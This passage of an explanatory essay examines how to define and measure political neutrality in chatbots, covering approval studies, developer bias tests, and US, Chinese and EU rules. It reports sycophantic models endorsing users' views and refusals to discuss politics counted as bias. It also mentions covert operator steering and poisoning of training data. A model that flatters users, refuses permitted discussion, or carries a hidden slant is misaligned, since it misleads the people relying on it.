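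The first step is to drop any answer if another one gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The rule then selects the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap

|s₁ − s₂|

where s₁ and s₂ are the approval scores from the two sides. Here are invented scores for three answers about the minimum wage:

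| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the increase | 90% | 35% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 60% | 60% |
| Declines to discuss it | 35% | 35% |

The two groups approve of the refusal equally, but both prefer the two-sided answer, so the rule excludes the refusal. Approval of the one-sided answer differs by 55 points between the groups, while approval of the two-sided answer doesn't differ, so the rule selects the two-sided answer. Choosing the highest average would instead select the one-sided answer, which averages 62.5 percent against 60 for the two-sided answer when the groups are the same size. If supporters make up 70 percent of the public, the one-sided answer's average rises to 73.5 percent. Requiring equal approval gives the smaller group as much weight as the larger one.

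To illustrate the rule, Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer leaned toward no, another said it might be, and a third gave arguments for each view. Stray expects the third to be the best default, but suggests it might win only 20 percent approval from each side, because people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as hostile.

Stray and colleagues then tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, deportation and school vouchers. They took 200 questions, some neutral and some angry, from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question normally, and GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one with a short paragraph for both. Participants gave their position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. In the table, 0 means strong disagreement with the statement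 "I approve of this AI response," 0.5 is the middle of the scale, and 1 means strong agreement.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
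| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-sided answer was on the Pareto frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, and for 12 it had the smallest gap of any answer on the frontier. Grok's default answers show why equal appeal to both sides isn't enough. Their average gap was just as small, but both sides liked the two-sided answer better, and Grok reached the frontier on only one issue. Grok's gap was also larger on some issues than its average suggests, since its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and more to conservatives on deportation.

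Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views. In this study, the preference was modest, with approval of the two-sided answer less than 10 percent lower than approval of an answer that took the participant's own side. The gap was larger on some issues, at 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on police funding. One participant rejected a two-sided answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin."

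An approval score of 0.68 is closer to "agree" than to the middle of the scale, but it doesn't mean 68 percent of people approved. The study compared only eight answers to each question, so a better one may exist. Approval was lower when the question was emotionally or politically charged.

Equal approval can also favor a false answer. Suppose both sides in a debate about police funding wrongly believe that crime is rising. If an answer that repeats this mistake before making each side's case gets 70 percent approval from both, and one that corrects it gets 55 percent, the rule would select the false answer. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push models toward accuracy, but this only works if at least one side notices the error. They leave the question to later research and can't answer it with their own results, because they chose issues that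 depend on values.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from charged liberal to charged conservative. A neutral question about the Mexican border asks about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version says that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

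- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

This mostly assumes the both-sides definition, and it counts unjustified refusal as bias. OpenAI calls its goal objectivity, and also expects a model's reasoning and coverage to stay the same however slanted the question is.

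The worst older model, o3, scored 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, that estimate would be consistent with signs of bias in up to 1 percent of political responses.

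Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair are for the same kind of response, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story, but from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

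The comparison wasn't entirely equal because the Claude models had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Gemini still came first. Llama's low score also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as grader, sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer seemed helpful but didn't do what the user asked. The GPT-5 and Claude graders agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar test, so the models were more consistent graders, though not necessarily more accurate.

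Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46 percent of answers. Most of its answers would therefore fail a strict both-sides standard, even though it treated the two sides almost equally well.

In 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The score improved on requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show much difference between new Claude models.

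Different definitions of neutrality also rank the models differently. Llama 4 Maverick did much worse than GPT on Anthropic's test, but in the approval study its gap between liberals and conservatives was slightly smaller than GPT's. The two studies used different GPT versions, which may explain part of this. But a model can also give both sides equally good help on request and still lean toward one side when a user simply asks a question.

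### Facts that one side rejects

The definitions conflict most sharply when one side rejects a fact. The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy* reports that dozens of Republicans won primary elections in 2026 while rejecting the result of the 2020 presidential election. If a user asks who won in 2020, a model faithful to the evidence would say that Joe Biden did. A model that strictly presented both sides would add the case that the election was stolen, and a model that avoided politics would not answer.

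Seeking equal approval from both parties might favor a vague answer. Suppose 95 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approve of a plain statement that Biden won the 2020 election, while 55 percent of each approve of an answer that calls the result disputed. Both answers are on the Pareto frontier because neither has higher approval in both parties, but the vague one has no gap between the parties. People's objections to misleading claims can't correct this, because those who reject the result will consider the true answer misleading.

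Stray uses the shape of the Earth as an example. A model shouldn't normally hedge about it, because constant qualifications would waste everyone's time. But if the user believes in a flat Earth, or if an important policy debate depends on the question, Stray thinks the model should include the best arguments for a flat Earth, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will prove more convincing. This treats the user with respect, but it means the space a false claim gets depends on who is asking and how many people believe it.

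Anthropic and OpenAI both limit balance where the facts are clear. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus." OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist. These rules avoid false balance, but someone has to decide whether a consensus exists or a view is legitimate.

Anthropic's grading can also conflict with its rule on accuracy. Some of its paired requests ask what research supports a position, and the grader checks whether both answers give equally strong evidence. If the research mostly supports one side, an accurate model should give stronger evidence for that side, and could lose points for it.

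A model can sometimes avoid the conflict by separating facts from values. Stray and colleagues used a question about carbon taxes instead of one about whether the climate is changing. Similarly, a model could state that human activity is warming the planet and then give the arguments for and against a carbon tax. This works less well for people who oppose the tax because they reject the science, since the answer leaves out their main reason.

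### Which views count as sides

Most of these definitions require someone to decide whose views to include. Stray would include a position if many people hold it or if it matters to many people, even if its arguments are weak. In practice, researchers can survey only a few groups, perhaps three to five. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* warns that approval ratings can also be manipulated. A movement that made itself look larger than it is, for instance by planting text in a model's training data, could get its view into more answers.

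One proposal from Stray and colleagues is to choose the sides by applying a formula to survey data. If the researcher allows k positions, any group of like-minded people that makes up at least 1/k of the population is guaranteed one. With four positions, for example, the threshold is a quarter of the population. The same rule applies to every group, but whoever sets k still decides how large a minority must be to have that guarantee.

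The sides can also be groups other than the political parties. Participants' views on labor unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative on other issues. A test that compared only Democrats and Republicans could miss an answer that pleased both parties but angered death penalty opponents in each.

People sometimes disagree about whether an issue has sides at all. Fisher and colleagues decided that models should answer questions about the rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, without balancing viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of these questions, which is a fault only to people who consider these rights beyond dispute.

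Equal treatment can also be unfair when one side has much more power, and critics of formal equality argue that it preserves existing injustice. Stray and colleagues reply that requiring equal approval from each side already gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right. But group size doesn't always match social power, and a small, wealthy group would get the same extra weight as a small, poor one.

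Outside the United States, the sides in a dispute may be countries. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Uniform neutrality would require the same answer in both languages, but it doesn't determine what that answer should be. Measuring equal approval would require ratings from Armenians and Azerbaijanis, but the approval study surveyed only people in the United States.

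## Who should decide what counts as neutral?

Today, developers make most decisions about what counts as neutral, because a chatbot needs some default behavior before anyone uses it. Governments have begun to influence these decisions. The US government sets political conditions for the models it buys, and China sets them for every chatbot offered to the Chinese public. The European Union restricts manipulation and political advertising but doesn't require models to be politically neutral.

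### What the US government requires of the models it buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It covers language models that federal agencies buy and sets out two principles. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means models are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and developers do not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the output, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily access them.

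Under the exception, a civil servant can ask for the conservative case against a carbon tax, and the model can write it. A vendor could arguably also sell a model with a political leaning, as long as users could easily read about that leaning. The rule for developers therefore mainly targets a slant that is both deliberate and hidden. But the sentence before it, which bars models from manipulating responses in favor of "ideological dogmas," has no such exception, so a vendor can't be sure that disclosure is enough.

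The order gives one example of a dogma, in a phrase that Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) quotes as "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo known as M-26-04, White House budget director Vought tells agencies how to apply the order. The memo reproduces the same sentence but leaves out "such as DEI."

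M-26-04 relies mostly on documentation from vendors. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report biased output. A vendor could supply all of this without revealing its system prompt. An agency that wants to know more can ask about system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as those with paired political prompts. If the vendor sells a model that another company developed, the agency can ask what controls the vendor has added, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, moderation and filters.

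Steering vectors aren't on either list. A reseller's vector would fit under added controls, since the list only gives examples. It's less clear whether a developer steering its own model is covered, because the items about developers cover training, prompts and filters. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. That protects trade secrets, and agencies lose little by it here, because a vector added while the model is running doesn't change the weights.

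Another item covers changes a vendor makes to comply with the rules of any government except the US federal government. It would reveal changes made to comply with Chinese or EU rules and, read literally, Californian ones.

Contracts must let an agency terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts models under a free, open-source license, although agencies should still check them against the two principles. It also exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

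The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, 2026. According to Harper, the guidance makes compliance mandatory and provides three templates: one for choosing which disclosures to require, one for requesting them from vendors, and one for writing the principles into contracts. Each part of the military can adapt the language to the risk of a particular purchase, so the Army and the Navy may set different requirements for the same vendor.

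### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a standard clause. Its March draft mentioned "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion," but its June draft dropped the example, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft also banned contractors from embedding partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts "or other configuration methods." The last phrase would have covered steering vectors.

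Companies objected that they could not promise what the draft required. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" in systems they don't control (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the draft could impose duties on publishers of open models who never see any government data. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

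Software trade groups proposed changes to the neutrality rules. ACT (2026) asked GSA not to treat ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data as violations. BSA asked that the rules require "commercially reasonable efforts" and use widely available tests instead of undisclosed government ones.

The complaint about undisclosed tests has some merit. Since a model can look neutral on one test and slanted on another, a contractor can't know whether its model meets a standard it hasn't seen. But a contractor that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass the test. GSA could avoid both problems by publishing the method and scoring rules but keeping the questions secret.

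GSA issued the final clause in the fall and made it mandatory from October 19, 2026. The clause is a deviation from GSA's own regulations, so it applies until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes its main provisions. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the earlier rules on testing and termination.

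| | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | No favoring of "ideological dogmas" and no embedded partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Government tests | Unannounced, with undisclosed benchmarks | Automated checks for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses |
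| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | "At any time" |
| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs after termination for cause | No cap | At most 25 percent of the affected order |

GSA thus relaxed the contractor's duty but kept broad powers for itself. On a $2 million order, a contractor that loses the contract for cause could owe up to $500,000 in decommissioning costs. The contractor must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. To do that, it has to test the model before and after each update, and whether it finds an increase may depend on which test it chooses.

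The order and the memo still apply, so the ban on hidden partisan judgments remains part of federal purchasing. Contractors must still provide documents on the "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomes the cuts as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually."

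*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "fully open" model is one whose code, training data and weights are all public. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to the publishers of such models. They do have to pass them down to publishers who release only the weights, which is how most of the well-known open-weight models are released. The distinction is about foreign influence, but it also affects how well outsiders can investigate a political slant, because they can measure a slant with the weights alone but usually need the training data as well to trace its source.

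### China and the European Union

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values." The measures also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use.

In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements for checking this. A developer prepares one list of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from the first list and no more than 5 percent of a sample from the second, so a developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics altogether. The measures don't aim at neutrality in any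 of the usual senses, since a model that gave the Communist Party and its critics equal space would violate them.

The EU's AI Act contains no general duty of political neutrality. It bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. It also classes systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. (In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.) A campaign's persuasive chatbot would probably count as high-risk, but a general chatbot that leans left probably would not, because its provider doesn't intend it to influence votes.

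Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label that names the sponsor, and advertisers can't target people by profiling them on sensitive data such as their political opinions. If a party paid a company to make its chatbot favor the party's tax plan, the answers would probably need a label. If the company slanted the answers on its own initiative, the rules would apply only if the answers were designed to influence an election or legislation. That could be hard to prove if the slant were slight and spread over thousands of everyday questions.

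### Developers

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that decides for itself and publishes the result. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026. The new version is built around five values, which ask models to follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, companies that build apps direct those apps within the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

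The case for letting developers decide is that they know their models and can be held accountable. The company that trained a model knows what went into it and can test thousands of answers before release. If the company also publishes its standard, users and journalists can check the model's answers against it and hold a named organization responsible for any difference. They couldn't do this if the standard came from an anonymous committee or was never written down.

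However, a published standard describes the company's aims. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. When an answer departs from the Spec, outsiders can't easily tell whether the training failed or the company secretly wanted that answer.

The main objection to letting developers decide what counts as neutral is that it gives a few companies a great deal of power over political information. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, note that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, mostly through a single default persona whose character a developer can set out in one central document. They also cite Google's Bard, now called Gemini, which declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian that it answered in English, a default in which Russian speakers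 had no say.

OpenAI shares some of this concern. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company opposed a future in which control of AI is "concentrated in the hands of a few" and wrote that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The October Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose." But this doesn't limit the company's discretion, because a model that follows the Spec faithfully still follows OpenAI's idea of an objective answer.

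OpenAI can also revise its Model Spec whenever it likes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and considered them similar in philosophy and practice. But OpenAI had removed the passages on loving humanity and being curious, and had made a rule on controlling side effects one that users can change. It could change its treatment of political questions in the same way. Users might not notice such a change, though those who noticed and disliked it could switch to a competitor.

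A developer loses control of an open-weight model once somebody downloads it. OpenAI has published open-weight models, and its Model Spec can't stop anyone from fine-tuning them on a few thousand partisan examples. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis of the 2025 version, rejects the idea that capable open models make the Spec irrelevant. One reason to agree is that most people use a hosted app and leave its settings alone, so they get the company's default behavior.

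### Elected governments

An elected government has a mandate that no company has, and voters can replace it if they dislike its decisions. It can also require companies to disclose information that ordinary customers couldn't get. The Trump administration applies this reasoning to federal purchases, where the case for letting government decide is strongest because a buyer can normally specify what it wants. China's government, which has not won a competitive election, claims the same authority over what companies offer to the public.

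Letting governments decide is a problem because they would be judging speech about themselves. If an agency's chatbot is asked whether the president's tariffs have raised prices and answers that most studies find they have, an official could treat the answer as truthful or as "unsolicited ideological content." The final GSA clause allows the government to check for both. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version offered less opportunity for political misuse than the drafts. But Anex-Ries warned that even the duty to be accurate and objective leaves some room for an official to pressure a vendor.

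An early 2025 essay in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, made a similar argument before the order existed. Its writer believed that most models lean left, but doubted that the government should require neutrality, because it has no universal definition. The writer also argued that at least half the country would distrust any such rule from the Trump administration, and that Elon Musk's ties to the administration would create a conflict of interest because he owns a competing chatbot.

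The essay also predicted that companies might adjust their models simply because they expected the administration to disapprove. A government can therefore influence defaults without issuing a rule, which leaves no text to challenge in court.

In the United States, constitutional law limits what a government rule could require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a government may not interfere with private speech merely to create what it considers a better ideological balance. That case concerned social media feeds, not chatbots. Purchasing conditions avoid much of this problem because they apply only to what the government buys. They can still affect everyone else if a company finds it too expensive to build a separate model for the government. They may also be short-lived, since the next president can revoke an executive order and could consider different views dogmatic.

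A state has little control over an open-weight model once it leaves the state's territory. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, avoided many topics sensitive to the Chinese government. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version further trained to answer questions on those topics. China's rules still covered DeepSeek's own chatbot in China but had no effect on the American copy. The US government also lacks power over copies that people run at home. It can choose which models its own agencies use, and M-26-04 asks agencies to check even the free ones.

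### Users and operators

Many would say that people should be able to choose their chatbot's politics, just as they choose their newspapers. On this view, nobody needs to agree on a neutral default, because a socialist and a libertarian can each set the model to suit themselves. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter defending open-weight models that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run." The part of the letter that Will quotes is about American competitiveness, but the freedom to modify a model includes the freedom to change its politics.

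OpenAI also gives users and app developers much of this choice. Its post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that most guidelines in the 2025 version are defaults they can override. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that app developers could override even the defaults on objectivity and neutrality, but that intentional deception violated OpenAI's usage policies. Mowshowitz found the order of authority essentially unchanged in October 2026.

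One objection to letting users choose is that it could create echo chambers. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 percent more often than other people did, and that users trusted and preferred the sycophantic versions. People who choose the chatbot that agrees with them most may not be choosing what they would want on reflection. So far, there is little sign that this is happening on a large scale in politics. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory found only a tiny shift toward users' own parties.

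A user's history can also set a model's politics without anyone deliberately choosing them. A new part of the Model Spec covers how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants. Mowshowitz summarizes it as saying that the model should use this context silently or naturally when it can, without overgeneralizing. That is convenient for remembering a favorite programming language, but for politics, a setting that the user could see and switch off would better respect their autonomy.

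More seriously, the autonomy argument is often used to defend operators, even though it supports choices made by users. A woman who switches her chatbot to a feminist perspective is making her own choice. If a company that runs a budgeting app adds a steering vector against public spending, its customers haven't chosen the change and can't see it. OpenAI's ban on deception would cover some cases like this on its own service, but only if OpenAI noticed them.

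People with the skills to run an open-weight model can already decide for themselves what counts as neutral, since they can steer it however they like. Most people lack those skills. In practice, open weights give operators more new power than they give users, because one operator can serve a steered model to thousands of people who can't inspect it.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an interface that shows several personas at once, each with a different perspective, and lets users hide or reveal them instead of choosing a single setting. This would make disagreement visible and remove the need for one default voice. But somebody still has to choose the personas, so people would then dispute which views to include. Ghosh and colleagues also cite research in which personas drifted noticeably within about eight turns of conversation, which could make the voices more alike the longer a user talked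 to them. Their paper is a review of earlier work, and they call for studies of how people use such interfaces.

### Panels of citizens

The remaining candidate is the public, or a sample of it. Stray and colleagues defend a version of this, in which neutrality requires equal approval from opposed sides. The City Journal essay asked for a less direct approach, with regular tests by independent, nonpartisan organizations.

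Companies have asked the public for principles instead of ratings. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries and compared their views with its Model Spec. In both cases the company decided how to use the answers.

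Cross-party rating is attractive because both supporters and opponents have to approve of the answers, so neither a company nor a government can define neutrality to suit itself. Raters also judge actual text, where slant shows up. Two people who agree that a chatbot should be "fair and objective" can still disagree about its answers on gun control.

A large developer could afford to have people rate every major release, though not every small change to a system prompt. The American study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 comparisons for 24 models on 30 topics. Each comparison involved two models, so each model appeared about 500 times per topic. Testing one new model as thoroughly would take about 15,000 comparisons. Each participant completed about 18, so the developer would need to recruit about 830 people.

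The main objection to using a panel is that somebody has to choose its members, the topics and the questions, and can influence the result through any of these choices. A panel of Democrats and Republicans would not represent an Indian user, or an American whose views fit neither party. Panel members can also agree on something false. Nobody elected them, so it is unclear why a company or a user should have to accept their verdict, and the panel is better suited to an advisory role.

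A panel has no power over an open-weight model after its release. The panel's rating would apply only to the version it tested, but anyone could modify that version and keep advertising the score. The rating should therefore be attached to a specific product with specific settings rather than to the model's name.

### Setting the default and disclosing a push

All four candidates run into trouble because they have to decide where the middle is. Requiring disclosure of deliberate political steering mostly avoids this problem. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on immigration can both want to know if the operator told the model to favor one side. The City Journal essay suggested that a law requiring companies to disclose their training methods, data sources and known biases could win support from both parties.

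The exception in Executive Order 14319 already points in this direction, since it permits ideological judgments that users can readily find out about. But most of the disclosures in M-26-04 go to the agency that buys the model, so a taxpayer who uses the agency's chatbot may never see them.

A disclosure rule has to define what counts as a push. If every choice of training data counted, a developer would have to disclose thousands of decisions, which is close to what ACT feared. A narrower rule could cover any change made to alter a model's political answers, whether through system prompts, fine-tuning, steering vectors or the selection of sources for a search tool. Defining a push by its purpose also works better than listing methods, because a list goes out of date. M-26-04 came out more than two years after researchers introduced activation addition, but its lists don't include steering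 vectors.

Such a rule would miss accidental slant. Graham and colleagues moved a model to the left with workplace advice that seemed to have nothing to do with politics, and an operator who did the same would honestly report that they hadn't tried to change the model's politics. Regular testing could find such slant, but testers would again have to decide what to compare the model with. The simplest comparison is with the same model before the operator changed it, which doesn't require anyone to define neutrality.

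This comparison is possible only with open-weight models, because nobody outside the company has a reference version of a closed one. If an operator declares which model and system prompt it uses, an auditor can download the model, add the prompt, and put the same questions to this reference version and the operator's version. The auditor needs a lot of answers. Suppose the reference version supports a tax in 50 out of 100 answers and the operator's version does so in 60. Even if the two versions didn't really differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the figures were 500 and 600 out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The auditor still wouldn't know whether a vector, a filter or an undeclared update caused the gap, so the operator would have to let the auditor inspect its system.

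Disclosure also doesn't eliminate a slanted model's influence. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial only weakened ChatGPT's influence, and they weakened it even though ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists. A useful label would describe the change, such as "this operator has instructed the model to argue for lower taxes," rather than just call the model biased.

The duty should fall on whoever steers a model and serves it to other people. Someone who steers a private copy at home isn't hiding anything. A developer that publishes its weights can't know what strangers will do with them, and a platform that offers an unmodified model has no steering of its own to report. This would address much of what Nvidia and Palantir objected to in the GSA draft. Will quotes a similar principle that Nvidia proposed for data protection: "Obligations should follow the data, not the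 model's authorship." An anonymous group that ran a steered copy from abroad could ignore the duty, as it could any rule about defaults.
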